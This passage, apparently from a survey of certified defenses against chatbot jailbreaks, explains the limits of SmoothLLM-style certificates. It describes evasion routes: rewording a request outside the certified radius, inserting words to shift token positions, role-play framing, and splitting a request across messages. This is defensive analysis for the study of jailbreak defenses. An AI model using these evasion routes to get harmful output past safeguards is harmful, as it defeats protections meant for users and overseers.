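An image certificate is useful against an attacker who has to stay close to a given photograph, but a chatbot user can write any prompt. A certified radius of two tokens around a harmful request covers only that request and its close variants. An attacker can reword the request so that it falls outside this radius, and the detector may miss the new wording even without further changes.

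The certificates do not cover insertions or deletions, and even a small one can count as many substitutions. Adding one word at the start of a prompt shifts every later token by at least one position, so a position-by-position comparison may find that almost every token has changed.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) examined six defenses, including SmoothLLM, on six open models with 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources. The prompts are fluent and use devices such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. Removing a few tokens does not neutralize them, because the harmful content lies in the meaning of the whole text. SmoothLLM's formula offers no protection here, since a = 0 if an attack survives more changed characters than the noise makes. Pratap and colleagues report that character noise increased the attacks' success rate, which agrees with Chen and colleagues'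 results for ICA. Nobody had adapted the prompts to the defenses, so a determined attacker could probably do better. An attacker can also spread a request over several messages that each look harmless.

A larger certified radius is not always better, because changing a few words can change what a text means. Chen and colleagues estimated how many critical tokens someone would have to remove from each of their 50 requests before it stopped being harmful. On average, the harmful meaning was certain to survive only 2.12 changes. When GPT-4o restored the masked text, the average certified radius rose to 2.76, above this estimate. They explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful request from context after the critical words are removed, so the detector may still flag a text that is no longer harmful.

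Longer prompts allow a larger certified radius. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the average certified radius for masking with β = 0.25 rose from 1.44 to 6.84, but the estimated number of changes that the harmful meaning could survive rose more, from 2.12 to 14.60. Most of the gap between the radius and this estimate came from the noise, which affects critical words as often as unimportant ones.

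Certificates that cover changes to a few tokens make more sense when the attacker can alter only a few words of someone else's text, as in the news classification tests. For a chatbot, Chen and colleagues recommend using certificates alongside attack testing, monitoring, access controls and human oversight.
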